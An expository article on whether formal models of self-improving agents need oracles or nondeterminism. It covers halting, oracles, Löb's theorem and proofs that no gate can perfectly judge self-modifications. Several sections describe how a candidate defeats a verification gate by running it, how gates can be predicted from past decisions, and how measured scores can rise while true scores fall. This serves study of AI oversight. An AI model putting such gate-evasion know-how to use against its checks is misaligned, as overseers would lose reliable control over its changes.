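# Whether formal models of self-improving agents need nondeterministic or idealised computing power

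## What does it mean to give a model agent idealised computing power?

A self-improving agent is a program that can examine programs, including its own, and choose which one will run in its place. Researchers use formal models of such agents mainly to study what an agent could determine about a change before making it. For example, the Gödel machine, a well-known design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected score.

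Many of these models give the agent abilities that no physical computer has. Some agents have unlimited computing time. Others can consult an oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers questions no program can settle. The word "idealised" covers both abilities and several others, and they differ greatly in strength.

### An agent as a program that reads code

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as the finite file needed to run it, such as a trained model together with its code. That file is a string of bits, which can be read as a whole number p. On a given input, the agent either produces an output or runs forever. A proposed change to the agent is another number q, which becomes the agent's successor if the change goes ahead. This formalism makes no distinction between an agent that edits one line of itself and one that writes a new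 program from scratch.

The coding of programs as numbers goes back to Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. His machines read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Turing gave a mechanical method for turning each table into a number. For example, the machine that alternately prints 0 and 1 forever has a 47-digit number. He also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and reproduces what that machine does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, this works because the program and the record of its run are both written on the tape as the same kind of text, which the universal machine can copy, compare and erase.

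An agent can also read its own code using ordinary computation. This follows from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which says that for any mechanical procedure f that turns programs into programs and always finishes, there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. For example, if f(e) is the program "print the number e", the theorem supplies a program that prints its own number. More generally, a programmer can begin any program with the line "let e be the number of this program", and a program fitting that description will exist. So an agent needs no special power to inspect itself, but difficulties arise when it has to predict what a program will do.

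### The halting problem

The simplest question of that kind is whether a program ever stops. The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program eventually halts on that input, and no program can solve it. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof, which takes a few lines.

Suppose a procedure H could always finish and correctly answer whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use H to build a program q that takes any program p and runs H to find out whether p halts with itself as input. q loops forever if H returns yes and halts if H returns no. When q is given itself as input, it halts exactly when H returns no, which means exactly when q does not halt on that input. This is a contradiction, so H does not exist.

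Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. The paper never mentions halting, but Hamkins and Nenu think a qualified credit is fair. Turing wanted his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits. Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in his 1958 book.

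We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. A single program can run all programs side by side, giving each of them more and more steps, and list the ones that stop. Logicians therefore call the set of halting programs computably enumerable, meaning that a program can list its members one by one, though there may be no program that can identify every non-member. No program can list exactly the programs that never halt. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by checking both lists until a given program appeared on one of them, which no program can do.

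### From a step limit to an oracle

One example illustrates most of the powers that model agents receive. Let G be a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so it is true if and only if G never halts.

An agent with a step limit T can run G for T steps and report whether it stopped. Moser and colleagues use a score of this type, which counts a program as successful only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The agent always gets an answer, and the amount of computation needed is known in advance, but the answer covers only those T steps.

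Removing the limit but keeping the machine ordinary gives an unbounded agent. It can work out perfect play in chess, or use G to check every even number up to a 1 followed by a thousand zeros, because both tasks are finite, though no physical computer will finish the second by running G. The agent can take as long as it likes, but it must reach each answer in finitely many steps, so it can never have completed an infinite amount of work. It still cannot solve the halting problem, because the proof that this is impossible does not depend on how fast H is. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, an unbounded agent that only runs G will wait for ever. It might do better by looking for a proof, but no single method of finding proofs works for every program.

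An agent can solve the halting problem in a weaker sense if it is allowed to revise its answer. It starts with the verdict "G never halts" and switches to "G halts" if G ever does. The verdict changes at most once, and its final value is correct, for G and for any other program. The halting problem is therefore limit-computable, meaning that a computation can reach the correct answer after finitely many revisions, without necessarily indicating when the revisions are over. An agent that must decide today whether to launch a successor may therefore have a verdict but be unable to tell whether it is final.

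A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers, in a single step, any question about whether an ordinary program halts. With one, an agent could settle Goldbach's conjecture immediately by asking about G. But the oracle doesn't let an agent decide more questions than it could by revising its answers. By a standard theorem, the limit lemma, a program with a halting oracle can decide exactly the questions whose answers are limit-computable. With the oracle, an agent can run any process of revision and ask at each stage whether another revision is still to come. When the answer is first "no", the current value is final. Without the oracle, an ordinary program can use its current guesses in place of the oracle's answers and redo the work whenever a guess changes, but it generally can't tell when its answer is final.

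Eliezer Yudkowsky, in LessWrong's *Hypercomputer* (2016), uses "hypercomputer" for any imaginary device that can answer questions no finite computer could, however large. He thinks the physical universe is exceptionally unlikely to contain one. In his account, the weakest hypercomputer is the halting oracle, a "level-1" oracle.

The question of whether there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, illustrates why there should be oracles stronger than a halting oracle. Finding one more pair does not show that others follow, and a long gap does not show that they have run out. But given a halting oracle, one can write a program M that queries, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether a search for a pair above n would ever halt. M stops at the first "no", so it halts exactly if the twin primes run out. Whether M halts is itself a halting question, but about a program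 that calls a halting oracle. A level-2 oracle answers questions of that type in one step.

The first oracle in the literature was already of the stronger sort. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing supposed that mathematicians had "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems". He used "number-theoretic problem" to mean, in effect, the question of whether a given simple computable function takes the value 0 infinitely often. The twin-prime question has this form. He said nothing more about the nature of the oracle except that it "cannot be a machine".

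### Why an oracle does not cover the machines that call it

No oracle can always return a correct yes or no to questions about every agent, including agents equipped with that same oracle. Such an oracle would be convenient for the theory of self-improvement.

This follows from the proof already given. Suppose a device H answered every halting question about programs that may themselves call H. Write the program q as before: given p, it queries H on whether p halts with p as input, then does the opposite. Since q is a program that calls H, H must answer halting questions about q, and running q on q produces the same contradiction. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the argument works for essentially any notion of computation, including oracle machines.

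Turing's own 1939 version of the argument uses digits. Suppose a machine with the oracle could determine which machines of its own type print infinitely many digits. Then it could go down the list of all such machines and print, at place n, the opposite of the nth digit of the nth machine. This new machine prints infinitely many digits, so it must be on the list, at some place K. Its Kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is a contradiction.

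A halting oracle for ordinary programs avoids the contradiction only because q calls the oracle and so is not an ordinary program. A level-2 oracle covers machines that call the level-1 oracle but not those that call the level-2 oracle, and the same limit applies at every higher level. An agent with a halting oracle can therefore find out whether any ordinary successor will halt, but it cannot in general use the oracle to settle its own behaviour or that of a successor with the same oracle. Yudkowsky describes one way modellers respond, which is to put the agents on different levels, so that an agent with a stronger oracle and weaker axioms can predict one with a weaker oracle and stronger axioms, while the second can still prove things about the first.

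### Branching and coin flips

Nondeterminism is not itself a form of idealised computing power, though it is easily mistaken for one. An early version of the idea appears in Turing's 1936 paper, which distinguishes automatic machines, whose every move is determined by their present state and the symbol being read, from "choice machines". When a choice machine's table allows more than one move, the machine waits for an outside operator to pick one. Turing thought such machines suitable for work with axioms, where several rules of inference may apply at once, but he did not pursue them further in the paper.

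A modern nondeterministic machine may branch at each step, with no operator choosing the branch, and by definition it accepts an input if at least one branch accepts. For example, to decide whether some route through fifty towns is shorter than a thousand miles, the machine adds up the distances for a different route on each branch and accepts if any total is under a thousand miles. The definition is a convention for reading an answer from the whole tree of possible runs, so it doesn't require a device that picks the right branch.

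A randomised machine flips coins as it computes and is judged by the probability that it answers correctly. Under one common standard, which Moser and colleagues also adopt, this probability must be at least 2/3 on every input. For instance, a randomised program can check whether two complicated polynomial formulas are equal by plugging in random numbers and comparing the results. Equal formulas always agree, while different ones are very likely to disagree on at least one of the numbers tried.

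Branching and coin flips change how a machine gets from one step to the next and how we read its answer, whereas an oracle supplies facts that the machine could not have worked out. They therefore don't belong on the scale that runs from the step limit to the oracles. An ordinary program with enough time can go through the branches or the coin sequences itself, so neither feature solves the halting problem. An endless run of fair coin flips will almost certainly be a sequence that no program prints, but it is not the answer to any question chosen beforehand.

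### Formal proof and Löb's theorem

Many model agents act on proofs in a formal theory. A formal theory T consists of axioms, which a program can list, and rules of inference. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and a program can check it line by line. The usual example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

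Logicians write T ⊢ S for "T proves S", which is a statement about T made from outside it. Sentences and proofs are finite strings, so they can be coded as numbers, and if T contains enough arithmetic, it can express "there is a proof of S in T" as one of its own sentences, written □S. Unlike T ⊢ S, □S is a sentence that T itself may or may not prove.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories prove false statements. For example, if we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the resulting theory is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that relies on this theory will never derive a contradiction, but it will falsely believe that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic eventually finds one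 and halts.

One would like a theory to vouch for itself, by proving "if S is provable here, then S" for every sentence S. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this is possible. His theorem applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic:

If T ⊢ (□S → S), then T ⊢ S.

So T can prove "if S is provable in T, then S" only when it already proves S. Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. When S is the false sentence 0 = 1, the theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The statement "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T is consistent", so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for an agent that relies on proofs and wants to trust a successor with the same axioms. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

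### Halting and provability

A halting oracle is also a provability oracle for every theory whose axioms a program can list. Given such a theory T and a sentence S, a program can go through all the proofs in T in order and stop when it reaches a proof of S. The program halts exactly if T proves S, so a halting oracle can determine whether S is provable. Turing's 1939 paper already contains this construction in a different notation, as a search through the provable formulas that ends if the wanted formula is among them and otherwise runs forever.

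The translation is a reduction, a mechanical way of turning each instance of one problem into an instance of another so that a solution to the second solves the first. There is also a reduction in the other direction, so anyone who could always tell what Peano arithmetic proves could solve the halting problem. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because a record of the run is enough for a proof. And as long as Peano arithmetic is sound, it never proves "p halts" for a program p that doesn't halt.

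A true sentence may still be unprovable in a sound theory, and this follows from the halting problem. Suppose a sound theory T proved every true sentence of the form "p never halts". Then we could decide whether p halts by running p while searching T for a proof that it never does. One of the two would always finish, so the halting problem would be solvable. Hence, for every sound theory, there is some program that never halts but that the theory cannot prove never halts. Turing made this point about what he called a "logic", a procedure that approves only true number-theoretic statements. He observed that no single logic approves all of them. So when a provability oracle returns "no" for a sentence S, S has no proof in that theory but may still be true.

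Another common assumption, logical omniscience, can give an agent more than unlimited computing time would. A logically omniscient agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so a chess player of this kind who knows the rules also knows whether White can force a win. Ordinary probability theory builds in this assumption, because its rules give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent with unlimited computing time could also work out the answer for chess, because the game is finite. If such an agent believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic, it can eventually derive each of their consequences, but at any given moment it has derived only finitely many and cannot tell which of the remaining sentences it will derive later. A logically omniscient agent has all the consequences at once. If it can also report correctly, for any program p, whether "p halts" is among its beliefs,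 it can be used as a halting oracle.

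## Which powers would let an agent decide whether a change to its code is an improvement?

An agent that can rewrite itself needs a procedure for accepting or rejecting each proposed change, which Moser and colleagues call a gate. In current systems the gate might be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). Moser and colleagues prove that no ordinary program can be a perfect gate, however long it runs. We can therefore test each idealised power by checking whether it would make a perfect gate possible.

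### Sound and complete gates

The gate is a program V that receives two numbers, p for the current agent and q for its proposed replacement. V must always halt, and it outputs 1 to accept the change or 0 to reject it. The designer cares about a score J, which need not be computable. Moser and colleagues mostly use a very simple score, where J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A candidate q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p), which for this score means that p scores 0 and q scores 1.

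A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. In symbols, for all p and q:

- Soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p).
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

Either property is easy to get alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

Suppose some gate V had both. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so that J(p) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem a program can use its own number, so there is a program q that does the following on input 0:

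1. Compute V(p, q).
2. If the result is 1, output 0.
3. If the result is 0, output 1.

Since V always halts, q halts too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, so V has accepted something that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. Giving V more time doesn't prevent the error, because q produces its output only after V has finished.

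For example, a gate might run p and q for a million steps each and accept q if q has output 1 and p has not. The contrary candidate q starts by running this gate, which takes more than a million steps. The gate therefore runs out of time while simulating q and rejects it, but q outputs 1 when run to completion.

The proof assumes only that the score depends solely on a program's input-output behaviour and that some possible behaviour scores higher than another. It therefore also covers scores such as the success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in a simulated environment.

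### Rice's theorem

With p fixed, this result is close to a restatement of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on their input-output behaviour, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that, for any nontrivial semantic property, such as "outputs 1 on input 0", no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and claim no new mathematical technique. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate by running it.

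Yampolskiy (2015) had earlier applied Rice's theorem to self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He considered a system that searches through possible programs for a better version of itself. The system would have to test the programs it finds, and he argued that no test can determine whether an arbitrarily chosen program has a property such as being very intelligent. He thought that programs designed for a specific goal avoid this problem but face another. If a change makes the system better at chess and worse at poker, it is unclear whether the change is an improvement.

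Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program but leaves open whether we can settle the matter for a particular one. For example, we can see that the one-line program "output 1" outputs 1 without a general method. Fox also points out that many traits of machines are not semantic. The number of states in a machine's table is easy to count, and running time can differ between two programs that compute the same function. He therefore rejects the general inference from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is, say, moral or safely contained.

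A property can be undecidable even when Rice's theorem does not apply to it. For example, whether a program halts when given its own text is not a semantic property, but the standard halting problem proof shows that no program can decide it. Defining improvement as "the same answers in less time" would not avoid the difficulty, because the agent would have to determine whether two programs always give the same answers.

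The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result, as Moser and colleagues say. It rules out a single gate that is right about every pair of programs, but not self-improvement itself or a gate that is reliable for a restricted class of changes. For instance, if an agent may only alter the entries of a finite lookup table, a gate can check every entry.

### Looking for a single improvement

A gate has to classify every candidate it receives. An agent could try a less demanding task, which is to pick one improvement from a list of proposals if the list contains any. In the model, a generator produces an endless list of proposals for p. A searcher receives the generator's code, always halts, and returns either one of the proposals or "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it never returns "none found" when the list contains an improvement.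 Rice's theorem does not directly exclude a sound and weakly complete searcher, which can skip most of the list and analyse the generator's code instead.

Moser and colleagues show that no searcher has both properties for every generator. Let p again be a program that scores 0. The generator first proposes a program q, which runs the searcher on p and this same generator. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0, and otherwise q outputs 1. Every later proposal is p itself. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a generator exists. If the searcher returns q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p. If the searcher doesn't return q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the searcher must return something, but the only other program on the list is p, which is not an improvement on itself.

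This argument works only if the searcher must choose from the list. Otherwise, the searcher could defeat this particular generator by returning a one-line program that outputs 1.

Another compromise is to keep soundness and give up completeness. The gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof, in a fixed sound theory, that the change is an improvement. The Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind. Moser and colleagues show that every such gate misses infinitely many improvements. Suppose q is a program that outputs 1, and that it improves on a program p exactly when p never outputs 1 on input 0. A program that listed all improvements would then list every program that never outputs 1 on input 0, which would let us solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. However, a program can list everything that a proof-checking gate would accept. If the gate missed only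 finitely many improvements, we could add them to that list and make it complete, which is impossible.

With this simple score, the difficulty is in establishing the present agent's score rather than the candidate's. If we already know that p scores 0, then every improvement q has a finite proof, which is the record of a run in which q outputs 1.

### Branching

Suppose the gate is a nondeterministic machine that always halts. If it makes 20 two-way choices, it has 1,048,576 branches, and an ordinary program can run them one after another and accept if any of them accepts. So if the nondeterministic gate were sound and complete, an ordinary gate could be too, and we know that is impossible.

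Allowing some branches to run forever still does not let the gate accept all the improvements and nothing else. An ordinary program can run all the branches side by side, a few steps at a time, and accept as soon as one of them does. The set of pairs that such a gate accepts is therefore computably enumerable, but the set of all improvements is not.

Nondeterministic and ordinary machines differ in the time they take. Each two-way choice doubles the number of branches, so 100 choices give about 10^30 branches. For some problems an ordinary program can avoid searching them all, but nobody knows a way that works in general.

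A self-improving agent would naturally use branching to find a proof of limited length. Suppose the gate accepts q if some proof of at most n symbols shows that q improves on p. A nondeterministic machine writes a different string on each branch and checks whether it is such a proof, so it needs only the time to write and check one proof. An ordinary program can try the strings in turn and will accept exactly the same changes, but with an alphabet of ten symbols there are 10^n strings of length n, so the search soon becomes hopeless in practice. Whether an ordinary program can always find such proofs in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n is a form of the P versus NP problem, and most researchers expect that it can't. A model that gives its agent nondeterministic proof search therefore ignores a search time that may be enormous, but it does not let the agent answer undecidable questions.

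One exception is the unlimited choice allowed in some models of concurrent programs, whereas an ordinary nondeterministic machine has finitely many options at each step. Spaan, Torenvliet and van Emde Boas (1988), in *Nondeterminism, Fairness and a Fundamental Analogy*, argued that this unbounded nondeterminism can solve the halting problem. One part of their program keeps a counter that starts at 0, and repeatedly chooses between adding 1 and handing the number to the other part. The other part waits for a number n, runs the program under test for n steps, and accepts if it has halted. A fairness rule requires the first part to hand over its number eventually. Every permitted branch therefore ends, and at least one branch accepts if and only if the program under test halts.

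The power of unbounded nondeterminism depends on the fairness rule, which excludes the one branch on which the counter rises forever and leaves infinitely many finite branches. No ordinary program can run through all of these and then report that none of them accepted. A real computer would follow a single branch and produce a single number n, so its verdict would be no more conclusive than a test with a step limit of n. Unbounded nondeterminism should therefore be classed with oracles, although its name suggests that it resembles ordinary branching.

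### Coin flips

A gate that flips coins meets the 2/3 standard if it accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and any other change with probability at most 1/3. Moser and colleagues prove that no such gate exists for their score.

The first case is a gate that halts whatever the coins show. By König's lemma, an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point contains an infinite path, which here would be a run that never halts. So for any given p and q, there is a limit on how many coins the gate can flip. An ordinary program can therefore try every sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. For example, if the gate flips 20 coins and accepts on 700,000 of the 1,048,576 sequences, the probability is about 0.67 and the program accepts. This program would be a sound and complete ordinary gate, which is impossible.

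Some randomised programs halt with probability 1 but not on every sequence of coin flips. For example, a program that flips a coin until it gets heads would run forever if every flip came up tails. Moser and colleagues cover this case with a 1956 result by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro, which shows that a machine that halts with probability 1 and errs with a probability bounded below 1/2 can decide only what ordinary programs can decide. An ordinary program can imitate the machine by trying longer and longer sequences of flips, keeping separate totals for the probability of acceptance and of rejection. Only the total for the correct answer can exceed 1/2, and it eventually must.

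These arguments require fair coins, or at least coins whose bias a program can calculate. Suppose the binary digits of the probability of heads were the answers to all halting questions. An agent could estimate more and more of the digits by flipping the coin often enough. Such a coin would be an oracle, and the agent's extra power would come from the coin's bias, not from chance.

Randomness affects the contrary candidate q, because if q runs a copy of the gate with its own coin flips, the copy's verdict may differ from the real one. But q can instead calculate the gate's probability of acceptance, as the ordinary program above does, and do the opposite of the more likely verdict. The gate is then wrong about q at least half the time.

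Every gate, in every state it can reach, still fails on some candidate, even if its code is secret or it remembers earlier candidates and changes its behaviour. Secrecy makes this candidate harder to construct, so Moser and colleagues treat it as a defence against a particular attacker. They add that this defence may weaken over time, because whoever proposes the changes can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions or from a reviewer's comments.

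### Oracles

A halting oracle makes a sound and complete gate possible, as long as the programs it compares are ordinary ones. From q we can write a program q* that runs q on input 0, halts if q outputs 1, and otherwise loops forever. Then q* halts exactly if q scores 1. We can write p* from p in the same way. The gate uses the oracle to check whether each one halts, and accepts the change if q* halts and p* does not. The contrary candidate cannot be an ordinary program, because it would have to run the gate, which calls the oracle.

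A more demanding score may need a stronger oracle. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs the correct answer on every input, for some problem whose answers an ordinary program could check. The halting oracle can settle each input separately, but there are infinitely many inputs. A program with the oracle could go through them in order and stop at the first failure. A level-2 oracle can decide whether this search ever stops, as in the twin primes example.

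The contradiction returns once the candidates may call the same oracle as the gate, because q can then run the gate and do the opposite. As with halting questions, a stronger oracle only moves this limit up a level, and the gate must still be more powerful than the programs it judges. So an agent with an oracle could judge every successor that gives up the oracle, but not every successor that keeps it. Reflective oracles, which randomise some of their answers, are an attempt to work around this limit.

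Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a related limit on what an agent can become by rewriting itself. Lu gives the agent any oracle A and treats its problem-solver, evaluator and improvement procedure as data that the agent may change. Each change is a computation that uses at most A, so one fixed program with access to A can simulate the whole history step by step. If the agent always ends up with the right answer to some yes-or-no problem, that program solves the problem too. Rewriting therefore cannot produce an agent that solves the halting problem for programs that call A, even if the agent improves its method of improvement, and then its method for doing that, to any finite depth.

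In this argument, outside help has to count as part of the oracle, because test results, documents and a teacher's answers can all give the agent information it could not have computed. A single finite file is an exception, because a programmer could write all of it into an ordinary program.

Lu says explicitly that none of this limits how much an agent can improve in practice. For example, an agent could slowly solve some computable problem and store its answers in a table. The table can grow without end, so the agent can answer more and more questions quickly, although the set of problems it could solve with unlimited time never changes.

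An ordinary gate can also reach the oracle gate's verdicts if it is allowed to revise its own. At stage t it runs p and q for t steps each, and accepts if q has output 1 and p has not. Its verdict changes at most twice, and the final one is correct. But by one of Lu's results, no computable rule can always choose a stage at which the verdict is right. Otherwise, an ordinary program could use such a rule to be a perfect gate.

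### Knowing when learning is complete

Lu also describes a task with two parts, only one of which needs a stronger oracle. A teacher who is always right teaches an agent to answer yes-or-no questions. The goal is for the agent to eventually stop relying on the teacher, with a guarantee that it will answer correctly on every future input.

In one example the inputs are whole numbers, and the agent knows that the answer depends on the last three binary digits. The true rule picks some of these digits and answers 1 if an odd number of the picked digits are 1. Suppose the rule picks the last two digits. If the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, it gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that picks only the third digit from the end gives the same three answers, but the two rules give different answers for 1. The agent therefore still needs the teacher after three successful tests. If it had asked about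 1, 2 and 4 instead, each answer would have shown whether the rule picks a particular digit, and the agent would have known the answer for every number.

The agent needs a set of test inputs that is known to be sufficient. Suppose there are N candidate programs, each of which always halts with output 0 or 1, and one of them always agrees with the teacher. A finite set Q of inputs is a separating specification if any two candidates that agree on all of Q agree on every input. Given Q, the agent looks for an input in Q on which the remaining candidates disagree, asks the teacher about it, and discards every candidate that gave the wrong answer. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on all of Q, and can then keep any of them. This takes at most N − 1 questions and needs no oracle beyond what the candidates themselves use.

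Producing Q from arbitrary programs is harder. Lu shows this with two candidates. The first always outputs 0. The second outputs 1 on input t if a certain program e halts within t steps, and otherwise outputs 0. The candidates differ if and only if e halts, and in that case a correct Q must contain an input on which they differ. Running the second candidate on the finitely many members of Q would therefore reveal whether e ever halts, so a computable method of producing Q for every such pair would solve the halting problem.

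A halting oracle is sufficient. For each pair of candidates, the agent asks the oracle whether a search for an input on which they disagree would halt. If so, it runs the search and adds that input to Q. When the candidates call an oracle A, the agent needs the oracle one level above A. If the candidates are guaranteed to include no equivalent pair, the agent needs no additional oracle, because every search for a disagreement will succeed.

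A self-improving agent therefore needs much less computing power to use a correct guarantee than to produce such guarantees for all programs. If a designer proves that a particular set of tests is sufficient, which is easy for the three binary digits, the agent doesn't need the oracle in that case.

The impossibility theorem of Moser and colleagues covers only computable procedures, so it does not apply to a person who supplies the proof or who makes the decision in place of an automated gate. This limit on the theorem is not evidence that people can do what programs can't. As Lu notes, the undecidability of the halting problem does not show that humans can decide arbitrary cases of it.

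### Judging within a step limit

The remaining option is to replace the true score, J, with J_T, which counts only outputs produced within T steps.

Moser and colleagues show that a searcher for improvements then becomes possible if it also considers only the first B proposals and limits the number of steps the generator can take to produce each one. The searcher runs p for T steps, then produces and runs the proposals one by one, and returns the first one that beats p. If T and the generator's limit are both a million steps and B is 100, the searcher simulates at most 201 million steps. Anything it returns is an improvement as measured by J_T. If the generator produces each of the first B proposals in time, the searcher will find an improvement if there is one among them.

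The limits can vary with p and the generator, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts. The impossibility returns only when the score depends on behaviour beyond every limit the searcher fixed in advance.

The contrary candidate fails here because it runs out of time. Suppose q runs the gate in order to do the opposite of its verdict, and finishes after t ≤ T steps. The gate runs q, which takes at least t steps, and q must then produce its own output. So q would need more than t steps, which is a contradiction. Therefore q does not finish within T steps, its measured score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. Predicting the gate's verdict more quickly would not help q either. If q output 1 within T steps exactly when the gate rejected it, the gate's verdict would contradict the result of its own run of q.

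Similar limits work for agents that interact with an environment. Moser and colleagues assume finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a step limit for each round, and computable probabilities and rewards that are rational numbers. The expected reward is a finite sum that a program can calculate exactly, though perhaps not quickly, since two possible observations and twenty rounds can produce 1,048,576 different histories. If the probabilities or rewards are arbitrary computable real numbers, a program can approximate the expected reward to any desired precision but cannot always determine whether one agent's is strictly greater than another's. A gate could still accept only changes that are better by some known margin.

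### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

A guarantee about the measured score does not cover programs that succeed after the time limit. Most working systems that test changes before accepting them have such a limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true score.

Suppose there are ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and a program succeeds on a task by outputting 1. Its true score is the number of tasks on which it ever succeeds, and its measured score is the number on which it succeeds within T steps. The first program, p0, succeeds on all ten tasks but idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. The next program, p1, is the same except that it outputs 1 immediately on task 0 and outputs 0 on task 9. Each later update makes the same two changes to another pair of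 tasks.

| Program | Quick successes | Slow successes | Failures | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all five updates. None of the programs runs the gate or refers to itself, and nobody is trying to deceive the gate. The loss comes entirely from successes that occur after the gate stops measuring.

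A gate with a halting oracle would have rejected the first update, since it could have determined whether the program ever succeeds at each of the ten tasks. But an ordinary gate with a slightly larger limit would also have rejected it, because each slow answer arrives soon after the original limit. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed limit for routine decisions and an occasional re-evaluation with a larger one. A larger limit still has the same weakness for slower programs. It is an open question how quickly the two scores can diverge if the source of the proposals adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

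## Does an agent that trusts its successors by proof need an oracle?

An agent that demands a proof before every change does not need an oracle, because it can search for proofs and check them by ordinary computation. It will miss some real improvements, because not every improvement has a proof. It also usually cannot prove that a successor is safe if the successor itself acts on proofs, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. This limitation comes from Löb's theorem, which restricts what a theory can prove about itself, and searching for proofs faster does not remove it.

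### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine whose code p consists of two programs running side by side. One is a problem solver, perhaps a poor one, that interacts with the environment. The other searches for replacement code and a proof that the replacement is worthwhile. The machine may rewrite any part of p, including the proof searcher.

The searcher works in a formal theory whose axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, the resources each computation uses, the initial code and whatever the designer knows about the environment. For example, one hardware axiom might be that the instruction pointer goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps.

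Before it switches to new code, the machine must prove a "target theorem" of this form:

expected reward if the machine switches at time t > expected reward if it keeps p at time t.

If the machine keeps p, the searcher continues to run and may find something better. The right-hand side therefore depends on everything the machine might switch to later. Suppose a replacement would raise the reward slightly but delete the proof searcher, which would soon have found a much better replacement. Then the target theorem is false, and a machine with a sound theory can't prove it. This is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's changes globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its initial way of searching.

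Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. This assumption is too weak, because a consistent but unsound theory might prove that a harmful change is beneficial. The machine needs a theory whose theorems about rewards are true.

The machine searches for proofs by running programs that print them, giving short programs more time than long ones. A binary program of length l has weight 2^−l. In phase i, the machine runs every program with a weight of at least 2^−i for a number of steps equal to 2^i times its weight. For example, a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, so it gets 1,024 steps in phase 20. If the program needs 1,000 steps to print a proof, the machine will have the proof by the end of that phase, after at most about 2.1 million steps in total. The delay grows quickly with program length, and for a 100-bit program the search could take about 10^30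 times as long as running the program directly.

The procedure may be slow, but an ordinary computer could carry it out. The machine never has to establish that a proof doesn't exist. It uses its present code while it searches, and keeps using it if there is no proof.

### Improvements that have no proof

Moser and colleagues showed that a gate requiring proofs in a sound theory misses infinitely many improvements. To construct one, suppose a program scores 1 if it never deletes an archive and 0 if it does, and that the present agent p deletes the archive immediately. Let q be a program that searches all the proofs in a sound theory T and deletes the archive if it finds a proof that q never deletes it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

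If T proved that q never deletes the archive, q would find the proof and delete the archive, so T would have proved something false. Since T is sound, no such proof exists, and q searches forever without touching the archive. So q improves on p, but a gate that relies on T will never accept it.

This argument proves that q is safe, but it assumes that T is sound. A gate whose axioms included the soundness of T could therefore accept q. Repeating the construction with the enlarged theory gives another safe program that the new gate doesn't accept. A designer can extend the axioms to cover any particular program of this kind, but there will always be others.

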